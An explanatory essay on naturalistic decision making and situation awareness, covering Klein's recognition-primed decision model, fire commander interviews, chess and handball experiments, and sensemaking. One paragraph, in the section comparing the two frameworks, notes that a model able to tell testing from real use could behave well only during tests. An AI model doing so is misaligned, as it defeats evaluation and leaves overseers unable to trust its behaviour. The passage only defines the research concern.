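# Naturalistic Decision Making and Situation Awareness: How People Judge Under Uncertainty When the Stakes Are High

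## What problem do the two frameworks address?

Naturalistic decision making and situation awareness are two frameworks for studying people who have to judge an uncertain situation when a mistake may be fatal. For example, a fire commander may have seconds to place a crew, or a pilot may have to keep track of everything moving nearby. Naturalistic decision making (NDM), which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues began in the 1980s, is the study of how experienced people decide in real settings with time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. In 1988, Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and systems), defined situation awareness (SA) as a person's perception of the relevant elements of a situation, comprehension of their meaning and projection of their near future.

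*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) begins with a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander sees no smoke or flame at the front. He walks round the side, looks through a basement window, and sees the laundry chute and basement ceiling on fire. He sends his crew to the first and second floors to put the fire out from above, but they report that it has already passed the second floor. When he returns to the front, smoke is pouring from the eaves. He concludes that the fire must have climbed the chute to the fourth floor and spread the length of the corridor. He calls for a second unit, gives up on the hoses and orders a room-by-room search. Everyone gets out. The building is gutted, although the second unit arrives within ten minutes.

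A pilot's difficulty lies more in keeping up with a changing situation than in giving any single order. Endsley describes this problem in a chapter of Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994). A pilot has to follow the state of the aircraft, the conditions outside, the route, other aircraft and, in war, hostile forces, and even a small lapse can be catastrophic. An air traffic controller has the same problem with many aircraft at once, and needs to know where each one is and where it will shortly be in relation to the others.

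### The classical model of choice

Decision researchers already had a precise account of how a person should choose, which psychologists adopted in the 1950s from economics and game theory. In this account, the decision maker lists the options, picks the dimensions that matter, gives each a weight, rates every option on every dimension, multiplies the ratings by the weights, and takes the option with the highest total.

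Suppose a buyer is comparing three cars, rates each from 0 to 10 (a high rating for cost means a cheap car), and cares most about cost:

| | Cost (weight 0.5) | Safety (weight 0.3) | Fun (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6.3 |
| Car B | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Car C | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6.6 |

Car A's total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.3. Car C has the highest total, though it scores highest only on fun, because a strength on one dimension can make up for a weakness on another. Theorists call such a method compensatory. When an option's outcome is uncertain, the decision maker also multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results to get the option's expected utility.

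The ranking depends on the weights. If the buyer moves 0.1 of weight from fun to safety, Car B leads with 6.7 and Car C drops to last with 6.3. A car buyer can accept this and take time to reconsider. For the apartment fire, Klein and colleagues list six possible actions, including attacking the fire from the basement or the roof, searching for residents and protecting the buildings next door. They also list five dimensions for comparing the actions, such as saving lives, limiting the risk to firefighters and stopping the spread. The commander would need thirty ratings and five weights. Smoke at the eaves would then put most of the ratings out of date, and the weights too, because the commander's priority has moved from the building to the people in it.

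The model requires a known set of options, goals settled enough to be expressed in numbers, information good enough to support the ratings, and time. A fire commander may have none of these. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, found only three applicable studies on the effects of time pressure. In two, training in analytical methods improved people's performance when they had enough time, with no sign of a benefit when they did not. In the third, time pressure made people worse at applying their own decision rules. These results are consistent, but three studies are limited evidence. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, made a stronger claim to an audience of fire specialists, that people who follow the model exactly decide worse than people who simply use their experience. He named no studies and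 gave no figures, so that claim deserves more caution.

Disappointing results in practice did as much as experiments to turn researchers away from the model. According to Klein (2008), training courses and decision aids based on it did not improve decisions, and people in the field found them cumbersome and did not adopt them.

Defenders of the classical model reply that it is meant as a standard for how people should choose, and that a standard is not false because people fall short of it. In their chapter of Klein and colleagues' *Decision Making in Action*, Lee Roy Beach and Raanan Lipshitz quote one theorist who considers behaviour that departs from expected utility incoherent, and the search for some other rationality in it a waste of time. Beach and Lipshitz object to judging every decision by the theory, but they accept that it suits some tasks. Other contributors to the book recommend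 it for choosing the site of a nuclear power plant, where the consequences are grave and many parties need a common framework. The dispute is over what follows when the model's inputs are missing. If nobody can list the options or assign the weights before the roof collapses, the commander has no calculated best choice to miss, and it becomes more useful to find out how good commanders manage.

### The settings that NDM researchers study

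The apartment fire is an extreme case of conditions found in many jobs. Klein and colleagues name eight of these conditions.

The two frameworks address problems that have no clear structure at the start, so people must first work out what the problem is. In one case, a banker wakes with blinding pain in the lower left of his face. An emergency physician suspects stress, a dentist replaces two fillings, an endodontist performs a root canal, and the attacks get worse. A neurologist then recognises trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder, within five minutes, and with the right drug the man is free of pain in two weeks. Comparing treatments more carefully would not have helped the dentist, who had misidentified the problem.

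Information is incomplete or ambiguous, and it changes while people are using it. It may even be false on purpose. In a business case that the book's contributors assembled from several real ones, a computer firm hears that a rival is about to ship a better product. Its chief executive has to decide over a weekend whether to rush out an untested device or to treat the announcement as a bluff. (She kept to the schedule; the rival never entered the market.)

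Goals are vague, conflict with each other, or change. A fire commander wants to save the building and keep the crew out of danger, but no one has told him how much risk to the crew is acceptable to save the building.

People act, see what happens, and use the result to decide what to do next. A doctor may prescribe a drug partly as a treatment and partly as a test, because a patient who responds probably had the infection the doctor suspected. Early mistakes can also be informative if the results come soon enough after the action for people to connect the two.

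Time is short and the stakes are high, so people become stressed and tired and tend to reason in simpler ways. Several people usually share the decision, and they may understand the situation differently. They also work inside an organisation with its own rules and priorities. In *Naturalistic Decision Making*, Klein (1993) gives the example of an airline crew whose handling of a malfunction reflects the airline's view of how safety ranks against the timetable.

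These conditions form a loose family with no sharp boundary. The preface to *Decision Making in Action* lists four key features, the first chapter lists eight, and Klein lists ten. Even time pressure is optional, since the banker's case went on for weeks. Unlike the list of eight, the other two include the decision makers' knowledge of their field. This may be the most important difference from the older research, much of which gave college students unfamiliar tasks with little at stake. A finding about a novice in a laboratory may not hold for a commander with twenty years of experience fighting fires, or vice versa.

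### Where the two fields came from

NDM has its roots in research on chess. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, found in work published in 1946 that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered them. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon described chess skill as a kind of perception. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that Chase and Simon estimated that a master can immediately recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 board patterns, and that strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn them. If this is right, experts rely on recognition for much of what looks like calculation.

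The US Army funded this research. In 1985 its research institute for the behavioural sciences started a programme to make decision research more useful in the field. Klein's small company chose to study urban fire commanders because they were experts at the kind of decision the Army cared about. The company interviewed 26 experienced firefighters about difficult incidents, and their accounts did not fit the classical model. The Navy became interested after the cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

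Other researchers were independently reaching similar conclusions. In September 1989 just over thirty of them met for three days in Dayton, Ohio, at a workshop that the Army sponsored and Klein's company organised. They worked on tactical operations, medicine, weather forecasting, nuclear plant control and executive planning, among other things. They had circulated outlines of book chapters beforehand and spent the time arguing about them. In the resulting book, Lipshitz counted nine separate models of decision making in realistic settings. Klein later wrote that the researchers had "all reached similar conclusions": people were using experience to categorise a situation quickly, rather than generating sets of options to compare. Their agreement is some evidence for this view because the groups had worked separately, though the organisers had invited people who already shared an interest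 in field settings. Meanwhile, researchers in a rival tradition, the study of heuristics and biases, were documenting systematic errors in human judgment, including that of experts.

SA was a practical concern long before it was a theory. Endsley traces its recognition among military aircrews to the First World War. Stanton, Salmon and Walker report in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* that the term hardly appears in English-language books before the late 1980s, and that its use then climbs steeply. Early writers disagreed about what it meant. Lloyd Hitchcock, an air traffic control specialist who spoke at the Orlando conference, had found it described as a skill, as a "sixth sense", and as a pilot's knowledge of the surroundings in light of the mission. Endsley's 1988 definition, with its three levels of perception, comprehension and projection, was general enough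 to cover power plants as well as cockpits, and it prevailed. Her fuller statement of the theory in 1995 had about 2,250 citations by early 2016, and researchers have since applied the idea to health care, sport and the emergency services.

Automation was a large part of the appeal of situation awareness (SA). Richard Pew, another speaker at Orlando, observed that people blamed advanced technology for taking away crews' SA while designers were promising to restore it. He also called SA "the Buzz-Word of the 90's", a fair warning about a term that could be made to cover almost anything.

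### Two questions about the same people

NDM researchers study how people choose, and SA researchers study what people understand when they choose. In the apartment fire, an NDM researcher would ask how the commander came to think of attacking from above and why he dropped the plan. An SA researcher would ask where he believed the fire was at each point and how far his belief lagged behind the fire's actual position. His first order was sensible for a basement fire, but the fire had already spread beyond the basement when he gave it.

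The questions overlap because an expert who understands the situation often has little left to decide. Klein describes an American cruiser escorting an unarmed flagship through the Persian Gulf in 1988. Two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began to circle, coming nearer each time, and the leader locked its fire-control radar on to one of the ships. This was a hostile act, and the captain had the right to shoot. A classical analysis of his decision has two options, to fire or to hold fire, and two possibilities, attack or harassment. Let *p* be the probability of an attack. If holding fire against a real attacker would be four times as bad as shooting down a pilot who was only harassing the ships, the captain should fire whenever 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means whenever *p* is above 0.2.

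The arithmetic is quick, but *p* is hard to estimate. The captain tried to imagine a pilot who meant to attack yet flew in plain view with his radar on, even while turning away, when the Iranians were known to have trouble keeping those radars working. He could not construct a plausible story. Harassment explained everything he saw, so he sent radio warnings, broke the radar lock, decided how close he would let the fighters come before he engaged them, and waited until they left. Klein regards the decision tree as irrelevant to what the captain was doing. One could reply that he was estimating *p* by other means. On either reading, he based his decision on his understanding of the pilots' intentions. Endsley builds on the same observation, citing both de Groot and Klein's fire studies for the finding that experts classify a situation first and act on the classification. She objected that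 researchers had built existing decision theories on static choices, such as picking an apartment or a car, in which the situation does not change while the person thinks.

AI researchers use "situational awareness" differently, to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as that it is an AI model, or whether it is in a test or in real use. This knowledge matters to them because a model that can tell testing from real use could behave well only during tests. In Endsley's sense, SA is normally a person's awareness of whatever they have to manage, such as an aircraft, a reactor or an AI system. A person overseeing a model can therefore have poor SA while the model has a great deal of situational awareness in the AI researchers' sense, and a measurement of one is no evidence about the other.

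## How do experienced people decide without comparing options?

Klein and colleagues began interviewing fire commanders in 1985. They found that at most of the points where they could see a choice, the commander had thought of only one option and did not feel that he was making a decision. They had expected a reduced version of the classical model, in which a commander has no time to rate a long list of options and so probably compares two. To explain what they found, they proposed the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, in which an expert recognises a situation as typical, thinks of one workable action and, if there is time, checks it by imagining how it would go.

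### The fireground study

The researchers approached ten fire departments, and seven took part. The 26 officers they interviewed (six lieutenants, four captains and sixteen chiefs) averaged 23 years' service, and all had at least 12. Each officer described at least one incident that had been unusual or hard to command. This gave 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. Nineteen had happened within the past year, and four had happened more than five years before.

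An interview usually lasted about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then went back over it to build a timeline, asking at each decision what the officer had seen and known, what else he could have done and how he had chosen. Klein's group later developed this technique into the critical decision method. The interviewers asked first about rules, calculation and the weighing of options, and considered other explanations only when an officer could not describe his choice in those terms. Any bias from this order should have favoured the classical model.

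The researchers analyzed decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. They found 156, about five per incident, and sorted them by how the officer had reached the decision. They counted one fire, at an oil pumping station, separately because it was so unlike the rest.

| How the officer decided | Pumping station | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 10 | 117 | 127 |
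| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

The officers made 81% of the decisions by recognition and 12% by comparing options. They estimated that they made 122 of the 156 decisions (78%) in under a minute. The researchers judged that in 61% of cases the fire was about to get out of control or someone's life was in danger.

Even the officers who compared options did not make the kind of calculation the classical model describes. One had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He could send the man up the remaining sides of the staircase or bring in a hand ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer. Another, who feared that a gas leak would start fires in nearby houses, decided not to break into an empty one because he did not want the public to see firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". Each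 officer based his decision on one consideration and did not look for further options.

The researchers had also expected officers to reason from particular past fires, but only three of the 127 recognitional decisions worked that way. In one, a commander noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen off a roof, and moved the crowd back. In the other cases, the officers had attended so many similar incidents that individual ones no longer stood out. They had instead a general pattern of, say, a house fire, with its usual layouts and the usual ways of fighting it. The researchers call this a prototype.

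The officers at the pumping station had no prototype to use. A large oil tank had ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, with a wind chill of −40°F, and the flames rose more than fifty feet. Fire companies came from six small towns. The site had no water and very little foam, and at first nobody was clearly in command. The chiefs struggled for two days, then stopped on the third to plan. The fire burned for a week, and they contained it largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and could see at once what to do.

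At the pumping station, the local chiefs recognised what to do in 10 of 22 decisions (45%), compared with 87% in the other incidents. They were experienced firefighters, but not with this kind of fire. The consultants, who did have that experience, decided faster. This suggests that recognition depends on experience with similar situations, not just on years of service. However, the pumping station differed in other ways. The chiefs decided mostly in groups, and 19 of their 22 decisions fell into the two lowest levels of time pressure, compared with 42 of 134 in the other incidents. They may have compared options partly because they had time and other people to persuade, and we can't separate these effects from inexperience using only one fire.

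### How the model works

According to the RPD model, a commander who recognises a situation knows which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what people typically do. A cue is a perceptible sign of the state of the situation.

In one officer's account of a fire in a plastics factory, recognising the situation gave him a goal, a typical action, a cue to watch and an expectation. He saw smoke coming from the front of the building and took it for a simple fire. His goal was to put it out, and the typical action was to aim the hoses at the source of the smoke. He watched the smoke's colour, expecting it to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the fire. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside and sent a crew to open the roof. They reported that the roof felt spongy. Inexperienced firefighters often think this of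 sound roofs, so he went up to feel it himself. He agreed with them and ordered everyone off, since the fire was probably right underneath.

The model has three variants, which differ in how much the commander still has to work out after first seeing the situation. In a simple match, the situation is familiar and the typical action fits, so the commander carries it out. Most of the fireground decisions were simple matches.

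When the commander understands the situation but is unsure of the action, he evaluates it by mental simulation, imagining step by step how it would unfold. For example, the leader of a rescue squad reached a crashed car with an unconscious driver trapped inside and none of the doors working. The other firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutter, the standard tool. He noticed that the crash had severed the roof supports and thought of pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out. He spent a few seconds imagining the lift, including the angle, the turn, and where a sled would support the man's back. After running through it at least twice without finding a problem, he ordered it, and it worked. If he had found a problem, he could have altered the plan or dropped it for the next one that came to mind.

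Another rescue involved several such steps. A semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down over a metal support of a sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of a Kingsley harness, the standard equipment. It fastens from the front, and he imagined that turning her over would endanger her and the crew, while fastening it from behind would strain her back. He rejected it and considered a Howd strap, which had the same problem, and he found no other way to use the strap that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It fastens from behind with one buckle, and he sent for it. All this took less than a minute, and he never compared one option with another.

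The ladder belt turned out to be a poor choice. Manufacturers make these belts for firefighters in heavy coats, and the woman was slender. She slipped through it as the crew lowered her and fell into the arms of a second crew, who had raised a ladder from below to catch her. The commander realised afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists, which had never occurred to him. In his mental simulations, he had correctly ruled out the harness (tests the next day confirmed the strain on the back), but he had overlooked the size of the belt. Someone who considers options one at a time also stops at the first that seems to work, and so misses any better option they would have considered later.

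In the remaining variant, which Klein added about ten years after the original study, the commander cannot tell what is going on and has to diagnose the situation before any action comes to mind. The cruiser captain in the Persian Gulf did this when he tried to imagine what the Iranian pilots intended. An earlier version, in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990), has no separate path for diagnosis, although the person can doubt a first impression and reclassify the situation. Its three variants are to act at once, to check the action first, or to consider several actions one at a time.

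Theorists had already proposed simpler alternatives to the classical model. In 1955 Herbert Simon argued that people "satisfice", meaning they accept an option that is good enough. Klein and colleagues agree, but they point out that Simon did not explain how people come up with such an option without first generating many. They argue that experience supplies one as part of recognising the situation. They reject elimination by aspects, which Amos Tversky proposed in 1972. In that method a person starts with several options, discards those that fail on one dimension, then those that fail on the next, until one is left. This can take a long time, and the remaining option might still be unacceptable on a dimension the person has not yet checked.

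### The fire in the basement

Case 4 of the fireground study, which happened ten years before the interview, best illustrates how expectations work. A captain led a crew into a two-and-a-half-storey house that had smoke but no visible flames. Within three minutes they had passed through the living room and could see flames shooting up now and then in an adjoining room. He took this for the source of the fire and told the crew to spray it, the normal procedure.

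The flames kept coming back, and the water did not reduce the heat. The captain usually left the ear flaps of his mask open, so he could feel that the room was unusually hot. It was also unusually quiet. "The quietness got me," he told the interviewers. "There was something wrong." He ordered everyone out. Soon after, the floor of the adjoining room collapsed, and he learned that the main fire had been in the basement beneath them.

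The captain had recognised a familiar kind of fire, so he had expectations about it. Water on the source should cool the room, and a fire hot enough to heat a room like that should be loud. Both expectations failed. The real fire was below, where the water could not reach it, and the floor presumably muffled the sound. The captain knew none of this when he gave the order. He had no theory about the basement and did not weigh leaving against staying. He attributed the decision to a "sixth sense", whereas the researchers think that the mismatch itself was the cue. On their reading, an expert can act correctly on the knowledge that a situation is not what it seemed, before having a better explanation of it. (How people replace a mistaken explanation is a separate matter.)

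This account of one decision is plausible, but the researchers found only three decision points in the study at which a mismatch made an officer reassess the situation. Selection may also bias the evidence, because a captain who pulled out his crew on a similar feeling and found nothing wrong would have had less reason to tell the story.

### Weaknesses of the study

The evidence comes from people's memories. Klein and colleagues argue that people remember unusual events at work better than routine ones, and they used the timeline to catch inconsistencies, but their report still contains two versions of the basement fire. In the main text, the crew get out and the floor collapses within a minute. In the longer account in an appendix, the captain is still inside when the floor collapses. The crew do not know that he has sent one man out to rest, and they shout that the man is missing. The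 captain believes them and stays behind, then escapes by jumping out of a window. The difference may come from careless summarising rather than the captain's memory, but it shows how easily details can change when a story is retold.

A deeper objection is that people may not know how they decide. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published experiments in which people were largely unaware of what had influenced their responses. A commander might compare two options so fast that he is aware only of the one he chooses. Klein and colleagues reply that they asked officers what they had seen, heard and thought at a given moment, and never simply why they had acted. They also note that officers held to their accounts when interviewers pointed out other options the officers might have considered. This is a good reply to the charge that the interviewers led the officers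 to their answers, but it does not rule out comparisons that the officers could not notice.

The researchers inferred many of the decision points. When an officer could think of no alternative, the researchers asked what a novice might have been foolish enough to try, and sometimes they had to suggest an option. The count therefore includes moments at which the officer saw no choice, which raises the share of decisions made without a comparison. A stricter definition would have given a lower figure than 81%. The researchers also had to infer most of the ratings of time pressure, and they counted answers such as "immediately" as less than a minute.

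Coding one incident took three to seven hours. Colleagues read and criticised each other's work, but the team did not measure whether two people working separately would put the same decision in the same category. The categories were also hard to apply, and the researchers admit they could not clearly separate recognising a prototype from following a rule with some sensitivity to context.

Finally, the researchers were interested in the process and did not score whether the decisions were right, though they noticed some errors of judgement. The study therefore cannot show that recognition produces better decisions than comparison would have, or even that it produces good ones. The researchers say they offer their data only as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model, although in the foreword an official of the Army institute that paid for the work calls the approach "validated".

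### Later studies in the field

Klein's company followed up with a study that compared very experienced fire commanders with relatively inexperienced ones. According to a summary by Taynor and colleagues, commanders again compared options in less than 12.5% of decisions, and the novices deliberated about options more than the experts did. The original study had not compared novices with experts, and this difference supports the claim that recognition comes with experience. When commanders did deliberate, they thought more about what the situation was than about what to do.

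Taynor and colleagues then tested the model in a setting where they expected it to perform less well. They studied 17 commanders who were directing thousands of firefighters at a large forest fire. These commanders had more time than urban fire commanders, had to coordinate with far more people and could rarely see the fire themselves. Two observers interviewed them at the command posts during the operation, so their accounts depended less on memory. The observers examined 110 decision points.

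The commanders relied on recognition for most decisions about fighting the fire, but they compared several options for most decisions about the organisation, such as negotiating for resources or dealing with colleagues. These organisational decisions made up 28% of the decision points. Taynor and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise, since the commanders knew more about fires than about negotiation. The task may also matter, because people who have to justify a decision to others need to explain why the alternatives were worse. The same commanders used both methods within the same operation. *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study* (Roth, Devorah Klein and Ernst, 2021), a review of decision models for the US Army, similarly concludes that decisions can come from intuition, deliberation or both, and that experts often rely on recognition.

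Okoli, Watt and colleagues (2016) conducted a more independent study, *The role of expertise in dynamic risk assessment*. They interviewed 16 fire officers, six in the United Kingdom and ten in Nigeria, about memorable incidents and examined 65 decision points. Officers followed standard procedure in 24.6% of these, adapted it in 63.1%, and had to invent something in 12.3%. Okoli and colleagues interpret the adapted decisions as pattern recognition. The officers' own descriptions support this. One with 32 years' service said he had perhaps five or six "templates" in his head that fit most incidents.

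However, the study only loosely replicates the original. Six of the Nigerian officers had eight years' experience, less than anyone in the original sample. More importantly, the researchers sorted decisions by how far they departed from the rules and did not count how often officers compared options. One decision they classed as adaptive may have been a comparison. The size of the fire called for a large hose, but a chief chose a small high-pressure one because he had seen cracks in the walls and feared that the volume of water from the large hose would bring the building down. He may have thought of the large hose first, imagined the result and rejected it, as the RPD model describes, or he may have weighed the two hoses against each other. His account fits both descriptions, and many of the decisions in the earlier interviews may be ambiguous in the same way.

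### Tests with chess and handball players

A laboratory test can avoid some of these problems by focusing on a narrower claim. The page *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* on Klein's website gives the model's most critical assertion, which is that experience can make the first option a person thinks of a plausible one. Researchers can test this wherever they can score the quality of an option, which they can do in chess but hardly at a fire.

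Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, studied which moves skilled players think of, and in what order. After rating each move, they found that strong players tend to think of their best one first. If people generated options more or less at random and relied on analysis to pick out the good ones, the first would be no better than the later ones.

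Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab applied the idea to sport in *Take The First* (2003). They showed handball players situations from a game and asked them to list possible actions, then choose one. In over 60% of cases the players chose the first action they had thought of. Those whose way of searching produced fewer options made better decisions and were more likely to stay with their first idea. Johnson and Raab proposed that people in familiar, loosely defined situations follow a simple rule, which they named "take the first". Generating fewer options may not have caused the better decisions, since a player who thinks of a good pass straight away has little reason to go on looking. *When to blink and when to think*, a later study of 54 handball players, found that those who preferred to decide intuitively chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. The experts were also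 the more intuitive players, so skill may have produced the preference.

The pattern also appears in people without decades of practice. Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues, in *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection*, followed 73 children aged 6 to 13 and gave them a football task. The children also came up with only a few options and tended to think of the better ones first. Thinking of better options first therefore seems to be common in familiar situations. The difference between an expert and a child is presumably how good the first option is.

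Two recent chess studies examined how much skill a player needs before their first idea can be trusted. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested 34 players, most of them at a European university championship. They grouped the players by Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. The ten masters averaged 2,506, the fourteen "experts" 2,227 and the ten "advanced players" 1,659. Each player saw four positions and, for each, had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates and four minutes to make a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess engine, had rated the possible moves from 1 to 5.

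The masters' moves scored 3.75 on average, the experts' 3.26 and the advanced players' 2.60. The masters' first candidate was significantly better than their second and third, but the weaker groups showed no such order. Extra time improved the moves of both weaker groups but not those of the masters, even though a score of 3.75 left them room to improve. These results are close to what the RPD model implies, but the groups were small, and the test of whether time mattered less to the masters fell just short of significance (p = .07). The masters also listed more candidates than the others (3.58 on average, against 2.75 for the advanced players), where Medvegy and colleagues had predicted fewer, but this difference was not significant either. It does not count against the RPD model anyway, because the model concerns what people do when nobody has asked them for a list.

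Moxley and colleagues had found a less favourable result in 2012, when both tournament players and experts with an average rating of 2,194 chose better moves after deliberating. Medvegy and colleagues explain the difference by noting that their own experts of about the same strength also benefited from more time, and that Moxley's group had not tested masters. If they are right, a chess player has to be extremely good before further thought stops helping. Most fire commanders have never had their skill measured, so nobody knows where they would fall on such a scale.

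Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment online with 92 weaker players, using the same positions and time limits. The first move was not significantly better than the later ones (p = .159), and players kept it as their final choice only 37.3% of the time. The stronger players among them again listed more moves, especially in the two positions that required precise short-term tactics. Raab and colleagues conclude that taking the first option becomes reliable only at higher skill levels. They also describe the intuitive moves as no worse than the considered ones, but experts rated the first moves at an average of 2.32 under time pressure and 2.93 without it, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

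Both experiments support a narrower version of the model's central claim, that the first option a person thinks of is good if the person is skilled enough. They provide little evidence about whether experts compare options, because the players were told to list several moves and then pick the best. They had to compare moves whether or not they would have done so in a game. The evidence that experts decide without comparing options still comes mainly from interviews.

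## What do experts do when a situation does not make sense?

The captain in the basement fire could act without knowing what was wrong, because leaving the house was safer whatever the explanation. In other situations, people need an explanation before they can act well. The banker with the pain in his face kept getting worse until a neurologist found a better diagnosis than the other doctors had. NDM researchers use the term sensemaking for the process of building, questioning and replacing an explanation of events. Sensemaking also contributes to situation awareness because, as Roth and colleagues point out, a person's explanation creates the expectations that direct their attention.

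### The data/frame model

Klein's company studied sensemaking for the US Army from 2001 to 2004. The researchers collected 14 accounts of getting lost while driving, mostly from their own colleagues. They also interviewed Army officers and reread old interviews with fire commanders, nurses and Navy crews. In *FOCUS*, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) call the result the data/frame model.

A frame is a provisional explanation, such as a story about what someone intends or a driver's idea of where she is on the map. One or two striking facts bring a frame to mind. The frame then affects which other facts people notice and how they interpret them. A driver who believes she is on the northern road will assume that any river she sees is the one the map shows there.

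Sieck and colleagues list six things a person may do next, in no fixed order. She can elaborate the frame by looking for more data and filling in details. When something doesn't fit, she can question the frame, or preserve it by explaining the misfit away. She can also compare it with a rival frame. If no frame works, she can seek a new one. If she finds a better frame, she can replace the old one, which often means going back to facts she had dismissed.

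An American officer in Afghanistan, whom the researchers call the Major, made most of these moves in the summer of 2002. He dealt with local leaders. In June, reports arrived that a provincial governor had been meeting enemies of the United States. Most of the Major's colleagues concluded that the governor was against the Americans. The Major thought he was an opportunist who did not realise how the meetings looked. He elaborated this frame with other facts: the governor supported the new government, had no military background and did not seem to be giving the enemy money.

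A second report in July made the Major question his frame. Then the governor left town for two or three weeks, which people in that area seldom did without a serious reason. The Major was now comparing his own explanation with his colleagues'. In August the Major learned that the governor had good reasons for the trip and had often been away before. When a junior officer asked about the meetings, the governor said he would go on seeing everyone with a stake in the region. This suggested that he was trying to improve relations between the factions. The Major considered the idea for the first time, but he gave little weight to a junior officer's meeting and preserved his own frame.

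At the end of August the Major and a senior officer went to see the governor, who listed everyone he had been meeting except the enemies. They took the omission as a tactful sign that he knew what they were really asking. The senior officer believed that the governor was trying to improve relations with the enemies. The Major trusted this officer's judgement and came to see the same reported meetings as diplomacy. Sieck and colleagues treat this as the true explanation, although the only evidence they give is the governor's account and the senior officer's belief in it.

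The case illustrates the model but does not test it, because the researchers started with four moves and arrived at six by studying incidents like this one. The model also does not predict which move a person will make after a particular surprise. Sieck and colleagues accept that the moves need a more precise description.

### Fixation

Preserving a frame is often sensible, because reports can be wrong and instruments can break. In fixation, a person keeps a mistaken frame by explaining away one contrary sign after another, and each explanation may be reasonable by itself.

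*The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 may have happened partly in this way. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off, along with the protections that normally keep the aircraft from stalling (losing lift because the wings meet the air at too steep an angle). The pilot at the controls apparently believed that this aircraft could not stall, and he kept climbing. A stall warning sounded, which confused him, then stopped because the measured speed was too low for it to work. He probably took the silence as a good sign. When the crew correctly lowered the nose, the aircraft sped up and the warning came back. The crew never found an explanation that fitted all of this, and the aircraft fell into the ocean. No one could ask the pilot what he had believed,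 so Klein and colleagues rely on the accident report and on conversations with another researcher. They mention that others blame poor training.

Sieck and colleagues write that novices tend to fixate on a misleading first explanation, while experts abandon it because they know what else could produce the same signs. Their own experiments only partly support this, and they did not measure how often anyone recovered from a wrong explanation.

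In one experiment, 60 people read the story of the governor without its ending. Twenty were laypeople, 23 had trained for the Major's kind of work but had not done it in the field, and 17 had field experience. Those with field experience considered more explanations than the trained novices (an average of 1.41, compared with 0.78). They were also more likely to question the evidence against the governor (77%, compared with 65% of the novices and 45% of the laypeople). However, they started out more confident than the laypeople that they understood the situation, which is surprising if they were keeping an open mind.

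The same people then read about Serb college students in Kosovo who travelled by bus under American escort. When the Americans withdrew the armoured vehicles, the number of riders fell from at least 60 a day to 10. The Americans had tried hard to reassure the students, but the students' mothers were keeping them at home. Five of the 17 people with field experience asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with three of the other 43. The same number in each group asked whether someone else was making the decision. Only three of the 60 thought of the families, and field experience made no difference. The experienced people asked better questions, but nobody answered them, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the questions would have led to the right explanation.

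Kevin Dunbar's work on scientific reasoning, which inspired the bus experiment, suggests that they might have. In 1993 Dunbar asked people to discover how genes control one another in a simulated laboratory, starting from a false hypothesis. Those who kept looking for support for the hypothesis never found the answer, while those who tried to explain the odd results tended to find it. Dunbar later watched biologists at work and found that the more experienced ones were more willing to give up a hypothesis. Some very experienced scientists even discarded good data that supported their hypotheses.

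A smaller experiment by Sieck and colleagues, with 11 officers, gave less support to the idea that experts are more open-minded. Experts questioned their explanation in no larger a share of their comments than novices did (32%, against 37%). One of the main findings the researchers report is that experts worked out the situation before proposing actions, while novices mixed the two, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). They call their evidence on whether experts are less prone to fixation "quite mixed".

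### Five ways of coping with doubt

People often have to act before they have settled on an explanation. Lipshitz and Strauss (1997), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, studied how they do it. They asked 102 students at an Israeli military staff college, most of them officers, to describe a decision they had made under uncertainty. The students wrote their accounts before the course began, so that its theories would not influence them. The researchers defined uncertainty as "a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action" and found five ways of dealing with it:

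- Reducing it, by collecting information, asking for advice or following a standard procedure.
- Reasoning from assumptions, which means filling a gap with a belief that one is ready to withdraw.
- Weighing the pros and cons of the options.
- Forestalling, or preparing for things to go wrong.
- Suppressing it, by ignoring the doubt, following a hunch or taking a gamble.

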